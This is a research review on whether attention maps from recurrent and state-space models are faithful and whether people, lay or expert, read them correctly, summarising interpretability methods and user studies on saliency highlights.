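*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports better results for hidden attention in models trained to recall the value stored with a key. The models' maps closely matched those of an ideal model without memory limits. The convolution shifted the keys by one position, so a high weight on a value came from a match with the key just before it. A reader who didn't know about this shift could easily misinterpret the map.

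Two methods from late 2026 address the steps between the gates and the final answer. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the memory of a video classifier at the position from which the classifier reads its answer. Once the gates are fixed, this divides the memory exactly among the video patches, but the link between that division and the final score is only approximate because later layers transform the result. In the small model, READ ranked frames more faithfully than MambaLRP on two of three data sets but was worse at ranking regions within frames on all three.

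The unrolled memory also shows a bias from reading order. The classifier's backward pass reaches the first frame last, just before the answer. On clips from Kinetics-400, MambaLRP ranked the first of 16 frames highest in 67.0% of cases and READ did so in 28.0%, compared with 6.2% by chance. On instructional videos, READ's top frame fell within the labelled step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on model size, a modest improvement over 44% to 52% for random maps.

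The other method, from *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), compares an image with a reference image and divides the difference in the output score among the inputs, the memory and the input-dependent gates. Its maps were more faithful than MambaLRP's when the test replaced pixels with the average colour, but not clearly better when it blurred them. Kakati and Puhan also found that contributions can add up exactly to the score difference without predicting the effect of changing part of the computation, a problem the three-input example shares.

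None of these tests covers the large hybrid language models of 2026. Pitorro and Treviso expect that LaTIM could work for DeltaNet, the family that includes Gated DeltaNet, but say that hybrids with attention layers might need a different decomposition.

### Tests with people

Nobody appears to have tested whether users draw correct conclusions from maps computed from gates. The closest work, *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026), compared MambaLRP maps of Vision Mamba with eye-tracking data from people viewing chest X-rays, photographs of birds and pictures of faces. It did not record people's reactions to the maps. The maps matched people's gaze well in medical images. In natural images, they could cover almost the same area as the gaze while their intensities were practically uncorrelated with it.

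Such a comparison measures plausibility, not whether people understand the maps. Pitorro and Treviso call for human evaluation of their maps, especially on complex tasks where a correct map is hard to define. They warn that users may mistake a partial explanation for the model's whole reasoning and trust its output too much.

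## What readers see in an attention map and whether it helps them

A reader can like an attention map but misjudge its shades, or read the shades correctly without making better decisions. Researchers have tested whether people like highlights from recurrent networks and whether those highlights improve their decisions. The main experiments on whether people read the shades correctly used random numbers and gradient-based scores, so they concern highlighted text in general. A simpler method, which doesn't require a map, is to compare the words the network weights most heavily with the words people would pick.

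### Do the dark words match the words people pick?

Sen and colleagues (2020) had people mark the important words in Yelp reviews and compared their selections with the attention of recurrent networks. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (Zhao, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) reports that Sen and colleagues found strong similarities for networks that read in both directions and significant differences for networks that read in only one. One possible reason is that a forward-only network has its fullest summary of a review near the end, so training may favour late positions regardless of the words there.

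How closely attention matches the words people highlight also seems to depend on the task. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot found only a loose relation between the two for a BiLSTM doing language inference. In that task, the important words in one sentence depend on what the other sentence says, while "delicious" stands out to anyone reading a restaurant review.

Changing the network can shift its attention weights toward words that people would consider important. Mohankumar and colleagues report that, on four sets of reviews and other opinion texts, the Diversity LSTM gave adjectives an average of 49% more attention than the ordinary LSTM did. This may help explain why people preferred its maps.

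Marked words are a crude record of what people find important, because a reader either marks a word or doesn't. Zhao and colleagues instead used eye-tracking data, which give a number for every word, such as how often or how long people looked at it. Their first dataset, ZuCo, has 400 sentences from film reviews, read by 12 people. The second, ETSA-II, has 392 sentences from film reviews and Twitter posts, which seven people read and labelled as positive or negative. They trained a sentiment classifier on other film reviews, ran it on these sentences and compared its attention weights with the gaze data.

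Of the four words with the highest attention weights in each sentence, about 50% on ZuCo and about 40% on ETSA-II were also among the four that people had looked at most. Both overlaps were larger than with random weights. Two random choices of four words from a 19-word sentence would overlap by 21% on average.

Random weights are an easy baseline to beat, though, because readers tend to skip short function words. In the ZuCo sentence "The film often achieves a mesmerizing poetry", "The" and "a" received 2% and 3% of the fixations, and "mesmerizing" received 32%. A program that excluded "The" and "a" and picked four of the other five words at random would share 80% of its choices with the readers on average, without using any information about sentiment. Some of the overlap on the full data sets may have a similar cause.

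The classifier's attention and the readers' fixations both fell disproportionately on adjectives, but to different degrees. Among the three words with the most attention in each ZuCo sentence, adjectives were 1.67 times as common as in the sentence as a whole. Among the three words with the most fixations, they were 2.04 times as common. On ETSA-II, the ratio was higher for attention (2.87) than for fixations (1.78).

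These figures come from a network that applies attention directly to word embeddings, not from a recurrent network. Zhao and colleagues also trained versions with an LSTM or a BiLSTM, but they left those out of the comparison with gaze because recurrence had significantly changed the distribution of the weights. The BiLSTM versions classified the sentences better, with an F1 of 67.6% against 65.9% on ZuCo and 82.3% against 79.1% on ETSA-II, so a developer would probably use one of those. Its overlap with human gaze could be higher or lower than the figures here.

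*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) compares eye-tracking data with the attention of three kinds of model that answer questions about a text: an LSTM (a recurrent network), a convolutional network and XLNet (a Transformer). In the LSTM and the convolutional network, attention closer to human gaze was associated with better performance. XLNet showed no such association, although it performed best. A map that resembles human gaze may therefore be a mildly good sign in an LSTM, but a model can perform well without one, and the resemblance does not show that the map is faithful.

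### Do readers perceive the numbers correctly?

If a completely faithful map gives two words the same shade, a reader should conclude that both mattered equally. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do so.

In the main experiment, 50 crowdworkers each read 150 short sentences from online reviews, with a red background of varying strength behind the words. They were supposed to imagine a model that judges sentiment and rate, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to it. No real model was involved, and Schuff and colleagues drew the scores that set the colours at random, separately for each participant, so that any kind of word could have any shade.

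No shade of red has a correct rating, so the researchers looked for distortions in the ratings. They fitted a statistical model that estimates how each property of a word or sentence affects the ratings when the other properties stay the same. If people read only the colour, a word's length should not affect their ratings.

Colour had by far the largest effect on rated importance, so people largely followed the shading. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that ratings rose because longer words have a larger area of background colour. They have no clear explanation for the fall.

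People also gave higher ratings to emotionally strong words than to neutral words of the same shade. They seem to have partly answered the easier question of which words they would have used themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why a full stop would be important. Readers may therefore dismiss the heavy weights that recurrent networks often put on full stops, even when those weights are faithful.

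Context also distorted the ratings. Participants rated the same shade lower in longer sentences and higher later in the session. Their ratings depended not only on a word's shade but also on its rank among the shades in the sentence. One participant explained that a word deserved a 3 because it was the third darkest in its sentence. Min–max scaling could easily mislead readers like this one, who don't treat a shade as a fixed amount.

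Participants also seemed to treat very pale words as if they had no colour. In an attention map, this would make a small weight look like zero.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 participants, who rated words for a supposed fact-checking program. Word length affected the ratings again, but they levelled off at about 15 letters instead of falling, perhaps because German words are longer. Sentence length and time in the session also had an effect again, but rank did not. German readers rated capitalised words higher, which is a problem because German capitalises every noun.

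A third experiment replaced the random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. It had 60 participants and compared three displays, with 50 sentences for each:

- The ordinary display coloured the background of each word, as before.
- The corrected display used the results of the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the colour weaker or stronger to compensate.
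- The bar display drew a bar for each word in a separate area, on a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

With ordinary colours, word length again distorted the ratings. With bars, this effect disappeared almost completely, which fits the explanation about coloured area, since every bar has the same space whatever the word. The corrected colours replaced the effect of length with a different one that was just as distorting. They also flattened the change in ratings over the session, but in this experiment that change was not significant even with ordinary colours. Most of the other distortions remained with both alternatives, including the effect of rank, which the researchers had expected bars to remove.

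Much of this probably applies to attention maps, because a reader sees only shades and can't tell which method produced them. But the experiment's English sentences had at most 11 words and punctuation marks, and were set in a fixed-width font. In a review of 150 words, where most attention weights are close to zero, readers may depend even more on comparisons between neighbouring shades. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the attention weights of a recurrent network.

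### Medical experts and three kinds of highlighting

The most detailed study of how much people like different displays of attention used a Transformer called XLNet. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), Carvallo, Parra and colleagues built a tool for Epistemonikos, a medical research database in which doctors sort articles by study design. XLNet classified each abstract into one of five categories, such as systematic review or randomised trial, with an average F1 of 0.97 on test articles. The highlights showed the attention weights from the model's last layer, averaged across that layer's attention heads.

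Five medical experts from different specialties each sorted 200 articles. The tool showed them the predicted category, its probability and the abstract. The abstract appeared either as plain text or with the attention weights shown in one of three ways: a darker background, darker text or a longer horizontal bar under the word. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability had been.

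They did not find the highlights very helpful. The table gives the average ratings for the comparisons that Carvallo and colleagues describe as significant.

| Type of article | Background colour | Text brightness | Bar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

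Bars ranked last in every case. This surprised the researchers, because people compare lengths more accurately than shades, and a standard principle of visualisation therefore favours bars. The predicted probability received average ratings above 4 for every type of article, whichever display accompanied it. Experts may want only this probability when the classifier is nearly always right.

The experts also rated their workload with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. The table gives average scores. Lower is better for everything except performance, which is the experts' own opinion of how well they did.

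| Display | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 46.1 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 61.6 | 49.7 | 27.8 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 24.4 | 36.5 | 55.3 | 42.4 | 30.3 |
| Text brightness | 49.1 | 35.1 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 43.3 |
| Bar length | 48.5 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 56.5 | 49.4 |

Readers reported the least mental demand and effort with background colour, but they felt least frustrated and rated their performance best with plain text. Carvallo and colleagues attribute the good scores for plain text to familiarity, since Epistemonikos users normally see it. The differences are small compared with the variation in the scores. For example, mental demand was 8.9 points lower with background colour than with plain text, but the standard deviations were about 25 and 27.

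Although the study covers 1,000 sorted articles, all the ratings come from five experts, so one who strongly disliked bars could account for a good part of the gap. The study also doesn't report how accurately or quickly the experts sorted the articles with each display. It therefore measures only what they liked, and their low ratings don't rule out that the highlights helped.

Crowdworkers read bars with less distortion from word length, but medical experts liked bars least, which poses a problem for designers. However, Schuff and colleagues put their bars in a separate area with a fixed top and bottom, while Carvallo and colleagues put theirs directly under the words, where they may get in the way of reading. Nobody seems to have measured both perception and preference with the same readers and the same bars.

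### Guessing emotions from a transcript

In *An empirical user-study of text-based nonverbal annotation systems for human-human conversations*, Kim and Yacef (2021) tested the attention of a recurrent network, along with performance on a task. They used recordings of actors in conversation and trained a hierarchical attention network with GRUs to classify the speaker's emotion as happy, sad, neutral or angry. The network's input was an automatic transcript that included descriptions of pauses, tone and facial expressions, such as a remark that the woman smiled. In one version of the transcript, words with higher attention weights were larger and darker.

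The participants were 104 students from universities in four countries, and half of the students were in linguistics. They looked at three turns of a conversation and guessed the emotion in the last one. Each student answered 15 questions, three with each of five formats. One format was the Jefferson transcript, in which specialists use symbols for pitch, volume and timing. The students also rated the three annotated formats on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100.

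| Format | Correct guesses | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 61.7% | – |
| Jefferson transcript | 65.2% | 41.6 |
| Automatic transcript | 67.3% | 68.1 |
| Automatic transcript with attention | 65.7% | 58.6 |
| Video | 76.1% | – |

Adding attention highlights lowered the share of correct guesses by 1.6 points, or about five answers out of 312, which is too few to be meaningful. None of the annotated transcripts was significantly better than the plain transcript, and video was significantly better than all the written formats. Highlights had little chance to help because three turns of talk take only seconds to read, and the students mainly lacked the speakers' faces and voices.

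The fall in usability is clearer, and the comments suggest why. Several students thought larger words were louder. One liked the version with attention because it "visually relays more information about relative pitch and volume", though the display contained no such information. Others knew what the size meant but found it hard to ignore the usual meaning of big or bold print, or complained that the network had enlarged irrelevant words.

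Kim and Yacef call the enlarged, darkened words a bad design and suggest darkening words without enlarging them. Their study gives no reason to think every display of recurrent attention would cause the same confusion. In a transcript of speech, size has another obvious meaning, which it wouldn't have in a hospital record. The students also never saw the network's own answer, so the experiment tested whether the map helped them read other people's emotions, not whether they understood the network.

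### Judging toxic comments

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) ran a larger experiment on decisions in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They took the highlights from their own recurrent network from 2018, using the version trained to select every insult. Each word is either highlighted or not, and the highlights should be more faithful than a map of soft attention over a BiLSTM.

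The participants were untrained crowdworkers rather than moderators. A first group of 108 rated the toxicity of 96 comments from Wikipedia discussions, and these ratings determined the correct answers. Each of the 480 people in a second group then read 48 of the comments and predicted what share of the first group had considered each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. They earned a bonus for each correct answer. Some saw only the comment, while others also saw the network's prediction, its highlights in red, or both.

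Carton and colleagues chose comments that the network would often get wrong. Its accuracy was 86% on ordinary comments but 37.5% on these. They chose hard comments because when a model is more accurate than its users, any explanation that persuades people to agree with it will raise their accuracy, even if the explanation is nonsense. An explanation of an unreliable model raises accuracy only if it helps people tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

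| What people saw | Correct | Toxic comments missed | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy, with or without the prediction. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, so it may have missed a small benefit, but the averages show no sign of one. People followed the network's prediction about as often with the highlights as without them, and they followed it both when it was right and when it was wrong.

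The highlights did change the kind of error people made. Compared with people who saw only the comment, those who also saw highlights missed significantly more toxic comments and raised fewer false alarms. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the red text and overlooked toxic passages outside it. When the network classified a comment as harmless, it usually highlighted little or nothing, and people were less inclined to question an empty map than a red phrase. The highlights would therefore be harmful on a site where missing abuse is worse than flagging an innocent remark.

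The one benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing a prediction slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, but highlights cut the time from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds. This is useful if people were checking the same evidence more efficiently, but less welcome if they were thinking less, and the experiment can't separate the two.

Two other groups saw the prediction with simpler highlights. One saw only the most telling passage highlighted. The other saw words that a basic classifier associates with toxicity, such as "morons", highlighted wherever they occurred. Neither group's results differed significantly from those with the full highlights. At least on these comments, the recurrent network's more careful selection was no more useful to people than something close to a word list.

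Carton and colleagues suggest that the difficult part of the task may be working out how others will take offensive words. People can already see the words for themselves, and a red background doesn't show how others will take them. *BiasX* (2023) fits this explanation. In an experiment with more than 450 participants, explanations in ordinary sentences, which spelled out the prejudice implied by a statement, did help people recognise subtle toxicity. The two experiments used different comments and set-ups, so they don't directly compare sentences with highlights.

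### Reading legal documents

Highlights should help more with long documents than with short comments, because nobody can take in a long document at a glance. The results from legal work are mixed. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* describes a program that uses an attention network to predict case outcomes and highlights the text by attention weight. In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably make their decisions faster or more accurate.

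Norkute and colleagues had more success with attention highlights in a program that summarises legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023) reports that legal professionals checked the summaries faster and trusted them more when the complaint had attention highlights. The added trust helps them only when the summary is accurate.

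Nielsen and colleagues then used the same summaries and highlights to test whether highlighting changes how people read. A pointer-generator network, which can copy words from its source, generated the summaries. The original design is recurrent, with an LSTM encoder and decoder, so the study probably tests recurrent attention. The researchers shaded each part of the complaint by the square root of its attention score, which makes low scores more visible.

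The participants were 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three complaints, with a summary next to each, and answered questions about them. Highlighting was one of the two things the experiment varied, and each student saw it on either all the complaints or none. Every second, the program recorded which lines were on the screen.

The highlights made no significant difference to how the students divided their time among the parts of a complaint, and the time they spent on a passage did not correlate strongly with its attention score. In one of the three complaints, students with highlights moved through the text slightly more uniformly, but the contents of a document seemed to matter more than its highlights.

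Nielsen and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because it suggests that lawyers would not simply skip the text the program leaves pale. But screen position is too rough a measure to show whether a student was studying a red line or the plain one below it.

The difference from Norkute and colleagues' results may come from the task. The highlights show which passages the network used to write the summary, and a professional checking that summary needs exactly those passages. A student with a different question about the case may need other passages, and then has no reason to follow the highlights.

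### Can people guess the network's answer?

All the decisions so far were about a category, an emotion or a level of toxicity, rather than about the model. Researchers can test whether people understand the model by asking them to predict its output, as in forward simulation. Treviso and Martins (2020) built such a test in *The Explanation Game* and applied it to recurrent classifiers with attention.

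They treat an explanation as a message. The classifier reads a text and makes a prediction. An explainer picks a few words, for example those with the highest attention weights, and passes them on without the rest of the text. A layperson, who can be a human being or a simple program, sees only these words and guesses what the classifier predicted. The score is

communication success = number of guesses that match the classifier's prediction / number of texts

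Treviso and Martins tested whether laypeople, human or machine, could use words selected from a classifier's input to guess its answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They compared attention with gradients and an erasure method for selecting the words, on film reviews, news articles, Yelp reviews and language inference. They report that attention did better than the other two across these tests. They also tried sparse attention, which lets the network set the number of words sent.

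This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether people draw correct conclusions from recurrent attention, but people could score well without knowing anything about the classifier. Someone given "dull", "waste" and "awful" could guess that the review was negative. Because the classifier was right on 91.8% of IMDb reviews, a person who always guessed the true label would score about 92%. A high score may therefore mean only that attention picks out words with an obvious sentiment.

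The message also differs from an attention map in having no shading or word order, so "not" and "good" may appear apart, or one may appear without the other. The layperson can't see what the explainer left out. Good results show that the top words are informative on their own, but not that a reader who sees the whole shaded review would interpret it correctly.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer to help the layperson guess correctly, and they report strong results with people on text classification. Such an explainer could learn to send the answer in code, as a hard selector can. To prevent this, they barred it from sending common function words and, by the end of training, hid the classifier's prediction from it on most examples. A stricter test would score people only on texts that the classifier gets wrong, where knowing the right answer doesn't help them guess the classifier's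 answer.

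## What a user must know to read an attention map

Most participants in these experiments probably knew little about how a recurrent network computes attention. A developer, by contrast, knows what the weight multiplies and can check a doubtful shaded word by changing it and running the network again. How much a reader can learn from a map depends on both this knowledge and the ability to run such checks.

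### Who reads the maps

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes three roles, which the team identified after meetings with a language-processing group and a computational biology group. Architects design new networks and compare how different versions represent the data. Trainers are experts in a field such as bioinformatics who train existing designs on their own data. End users apply finished networks to new data and want to find out what happened when a result looks wrong.

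However, they use "end users" to mean people like data scientists and product engineers. A nurse who sees a risk score next to some shaded hospital visits, or a moderator who sees a highlighted comment, knows far less about networks. Here, "lay reader" means anyone, even a cardiologist, who sees a network's answers but has never trained or inspected a network.

The LSTMVis tool is for architects and trainers. It plots hidden states, not attention weights, as lines above the text. Comments on an early public version suggested that even some of these users did not understand one part of the display, and Strobelt and colleagues removed that part.

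### Different pictures for different users

*Visual Reasoning of Feature Attribution with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Onishi and colleagues, 2019) presents AttributionHeatmap, a tool for people who predict which customers will leave a company. An LSTM with attention takes up to 12 months of events for each customer as input, and its predictions were right 78% of the time. The tool displays a grid of small matrices in which each cell stands for a combination of two values, such as one repair and no inspections in a month. Blue cells count towards staying and red cells towards leaving. Matrices below the grid's diagonal show how much each combination contributed, while those above it show how much that contribution varied over time, so the meaning of a shade depends on which side of the diagonal it is on.

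In the display, customers who had one unscheduled maintenance visit a month tended to stay, and those who had only scheduled visits tended to leave. Wang and colleagues explain that when a first visit fails to solve a problem, the company records the next one as scheduled. A single unscheduled visit therefore usually means that the engineer fixed the problem straight away. Unscheduled visits happen because something has broken, so a user who didn't know how the company records them might have concluded that breakdowns make customers loyal.

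The tool also assigns each month's weight to that month's events, but the LSTM applies the weight to a hidden state that reflects earlier months too. The analyst sees no reminder of this on the screen.

The later paper *Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs* (Wang, Wang and Ma, 2020) calls the tool AttentionHeatmap and describes it as suited to model trainers and data scientists. It also presents ViSFA, a simpler tool for analysts with no knowledge of machine learning. ViSFA ranks the features, removes events that it treats as noise and summarises the rest in area charts, with one set for each outcome. An earlier version let users set the noise level by dragging a line across a clustering diagram, but a slider replaced this after feedback. The slider is easier to use, but its setting can still change the pattern in the charts,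 and an analyst who knows nothing about clustering has little basis for choosing the setting.

One case study used the records of more than 1,500 students on an online course. An LSTM predicted with 75% accuracy which students would fail, and a BiLSTM did so with 88% accuracy. For visits to the page of assessment questions, the LSTM's charts showed the most weight on the early part of the course. The BiLSTM's charts highlighted students who did not open the page between days 30 and 80. A tutor deciding when to contact struggling students could draw different conclusions from the two sets of charts, although both networks were trained on the same records.

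The other case study covered 14,000 intensive-care patients. Among the events with high attention, antibiotic doses were higher for patients who died than for those who survived. Wang and colleagues warn that this correlation does not mean the doses caused the deaths. Doctors may have given more antibiotics to sicker patients. The scientist who commented on the charts found several patterns reasonable, but could not confirm the reasons for every change in dose without further experiments.

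RetainVis, designed by Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), a team that included medical experts, is more interactive. It uses an extended version of RETAIN to show how much each diagnosis or medicine contributed to a patient's risk. A doctor can delete a diagnosis or change the date of a visit, and the tool recalculates the risk. Users can also mark certain codes as more important, and the tool retrains the network to give them more weight.

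In a case study by Kwon and colleagues, a fictitious analyst called Jane finds a patient who developed heart failure although the network had predicted a risk of only 0.076. She suspects that some injuries in the record distorted the prediction, so she removes them and the related medicines, moves some visits closer together and uses the tool to give more weight to high blood pressure and three other codes. The predicted risk rises to 0.600. This shows what the tool can do, but it doesn't confirm her suspicion, because she changed several things at once and chose which codes got more weight. To test her suspicion, she would have had to remove only the injuries.

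Real experts were less enthusiastic. One said the contribution scores were one more thing for a doctor to check and might slow decisions down. Another found the displays partly unintuitive and hard to interpret at first sight. Both preferred a tool that would point out a few things worth looking at, whereas Kwon and colleagues had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses. *What is Interpretable?*, also from 2018, found a similar mismatch between 14 doctors' confidence in a neural-network decision aid and what 30 computer scientists expected it to be. Extra evidence did not always increase the doctors' trust.

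These case studies show that people who know their field can find interesting patterns with such tools, often with the developers' help. They provide no evidence about untrained readers, because nobody measured how often newcomers using the tools drew correct conclusions. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether RetainVis helps people solve problems. Experts are also good at finding a reason for a surprising pattern, as with the maintenance visits. A stronger test would include some displays with scrambled weights to see whether experts explained those too.

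### Reading one shaded word

Suppose a 179-word film review contains the sentence "The plot was not good, but I laughed all the way through," and a BiLSTM with attention gives the review a 0.88 probability of being positive. On the map, "good" is the darkest word, with a weight of 0.05. A lay reader would probably say that the program rated the review positive because the writer called something good.

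To judge whether 0.05 is a lot, the reader has to know how long the text is. If all 179 words in the review got equal attention, each would have a weight of 0.0056, so "good" has nine times its equal share. The other 178 words still have 95% of the weight. In a sentence of 19 words, the equal share would be 0.053, so a weight of 0.05 would be just below average. "Good" could not be the darkest word there, since at least one weight always reaches the average.

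The weight also doesn't show whether "good" counted for or against the prediction. For example, a review might have a total score of 2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.88, while the hidden state at "good" has a score of −4 on its own. With a weight of 0.05, that state contributes 0.05 × (−4) = −0.2, so the other states contribute 2.2. Removing the state at "good" and scaling up the remaining weights to sum to 1 raises the total to 2.2 / 0.95 = 2.32 and the probability to 0.91, which means the darkest word on the map counted against the prediction.

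The word "good" can have a negative score because the forward LSTM has just processed "not", which may itself be almost white on the map. Looking at the neighbouring words helps, but in a BiLSTM the decisive context can be anywhere in the review.

A network from another training run might give the same probability of 0.88 but put the highest weight on "laughed". A reader can therefore use the map to describe one particular network, but not to explain what makes the review positive.

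A lay reader can safely say that the hidden state at "good" counted nine times as much in the network's average as it would have with equal weights, but this hardly helps them understand why the program rated the review as positive.

### Checks for a trained user

A user with access to the network can find out more. The table applies six checks to the same review, with invented results.

| Check | Result | What the user may say | What it requires |
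|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the weight by the number of words | 0.05 × 179 ≈ 9 | This state got much more than an equal share | The weight as a number |
| Multiply the weight by the state's own score | −0.2 | This state lowered the score, given the other states | Hidden states and output layer |
| Delete "not" and run the network again | Probability rises from 0.88 to 0.93 | The answer depends somewhat on this word | A way to enter new text |
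| Shuffle the weights | Probability stays near 0.88 | Many other maps would fit the same answer | Control over the attention layer |
| Train again from new random values | Other words turn dark | The shading is particular to one network | Training data and computing time |
| Train with equal weights | Accuracy stays the same | This kind of network can do the task without attention | Training data and computing time |

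Users can conclude less from the opposite results than they might expect. If shuffling the attention weights changes the answer a lot, the answer depends on how the layer weighted the hidden states, but the shaded words may still not be the ones that matter. If the same words are dark after retraining, the pattern is stable, but it could be unfaithful in every run. If deleting a word doesn't change the answer, another phrase may provide the same evidence.

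Architects and trainers can run all six checks. A data scientist with a finished network can usually run the first four, if the software gives access to the network's internal values. A lay reader can run the first only if the map prints its weights, and the third only if the program accepts edited text. Lay readers cannot run the other four, including the one that shows whether a word counted for or against the answer. Designers could display that result for them, as RetainVis does for medical codes.

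A user can test the effect of a word without an attention map, by changing the word and running the network again. The map's shading may suggest which word to change first. RetainVis lets a doctor test a hunch by rerunning the network without any programming, which is perhaps its best feature.

The online course provides an example of a check that only a trained user could have made. An LSTM first processed 285 days of records, and its attention was high only in the first 180. ViSFA's developers retrained it on those 180 days and accuracy improved by 4%, so they could conclude that the network did not need the later days to predict the result.

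### Does expertise protect people?

The best evidence on how experts use visualizations of a model comes from data scientists working with tabular data. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, along with a tutorial and one of two popular tools that chart how much each feature contributes. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made the charts peak sharply at that age.

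Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong with the age. One didn't know why an age of 38 had such a strong influence, but said that the chart clearly showed it and that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features seemed the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but about as willing to use it as the others and no more likely to mention suspicions. Of all participants, two thirds rated the model as ready for use. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe the score on the charts for single predictions, and more than half did not understand it at all.

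Attention maps are harder to read than these charts because every score in the charts has a sign and belongs to a named feature. Data scientists who misread the charts could easily misread a map of hidden states too, although Kaur and colleagues did not test that.

People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. But the link between experience and caution was weak. Experience had a correlation of −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model. One person with four years' experience saw no warning signs in a chart with the wrong names, and another with two months' experience was worried by the peak in the late thirties. The type of chart also mattered, as people using one of the two tools read its charts more accurately and with less effort.

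General familiarity with AI may offer even less protection. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. This is a problem for designers of attention maps, because readers need the weights as numbers to compare them with an equal share, but printing "0.05" above a word may also make the map look more authoritative than it is.

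*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested explanations of a recruiting program with human resources managers. Showing the most important features improved performance, mainly among managers who knew a lot about AI. Yet these managers understood less overall, which may be a sign of overconfidence. Such results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey which found that user studies often had inconsistent results on measures such as understanding and trust.

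### Can people learn to read the maps?

*exploRNN* (Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment comparing two ways of teaching people how recurrent networks work. The 37 participants came from a university course on deep learning and already knew about simpler networks. One group used an interactive web page with animations of an LSTM and its gates, and the other read a text with the same content. Both groups took a little over 40 minutes on average, then answered 11 open questions. The table gives average scores.

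| Type of question | Text | Interactive lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| Explaining ideas | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| Applying them to new cases | 58.0% | 68.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the interactive lesson as particularly helpful for deeper understanding, but scores for explaining and applying did not differ significantly between the lesson and the text. Bäuerle and colleagues report a significant advantage for the text in recall (p = 0.028). That value appears to come from a one-sided test, which is hard to justify because they had predicted the opposite result. A two-sided test of the same figures gives about 0.056, so even this difference is uncertain.

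Students found the interactive lesson easier and liked it more. Bäuerle and colleagues suspect it may also have given some students an illusion of knowing, so that they stopped too early. That would be a serious drawback for readers of attention maps, who already tend to be too confident.

The lesson covers gates and memory, which a reader must understand to see why the hidden state at "good" can contain "not". It doesn't cover attention, and the questions did not test map reading. Students on a deep learning course also start with far more knowledge than a moderator or a nurse. The experiment suggests that motivated students can learn part of the background in under an hour, but nobody seems to have tested whether such a lesson helps people read attention maps correctly.

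A written explanation next to the picture would demand less of readers than a lesson. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) ran an experiment with 128 people in which a language model explained each chart in plain language, given its image and some context. With the explanations, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. Those who had seen the fewest such charts gained the most in understanding, trust or both. Truss and colleagues did not measure whether people read the charts correctly, so people may have become more trusting without becoming more accurate.

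A language model interpreting an attention map would have the same limits as any other reader, because the map alone doesn't show whether the state at "good" raised or lowered the score. A fluent caption saying that the word "good" led to a positive rating would just make the lay reader's mistake more convincing. Researchers can directly measure whether people read explanations correctly. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested how accurately 316 people understood explanations of model predictions with different kinds of guidance, but there is still no such test for attention maps of recurrent networks.

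### Train the reader or withhold the map?

Training is easiest to justify for people who use the same network every day and can run checks on it. They need to learn only a few facts, and the data scientists' results suggest that hands-on experience makes people read more accurately and act more cautiously. For example, a bioinformatician who knows that a position may be dark because of its context will test that position before basing a theory on it.

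Even with perfect training, lay readers who see only the map can't tell whether "good" raised or lowered the score, or whether the network would have given the same answer with its attention elsewhere. Training would mostly teach them what not to conclude. That is useful if they have to work with such maps anyway, but it is a poor reason to give them the maps.

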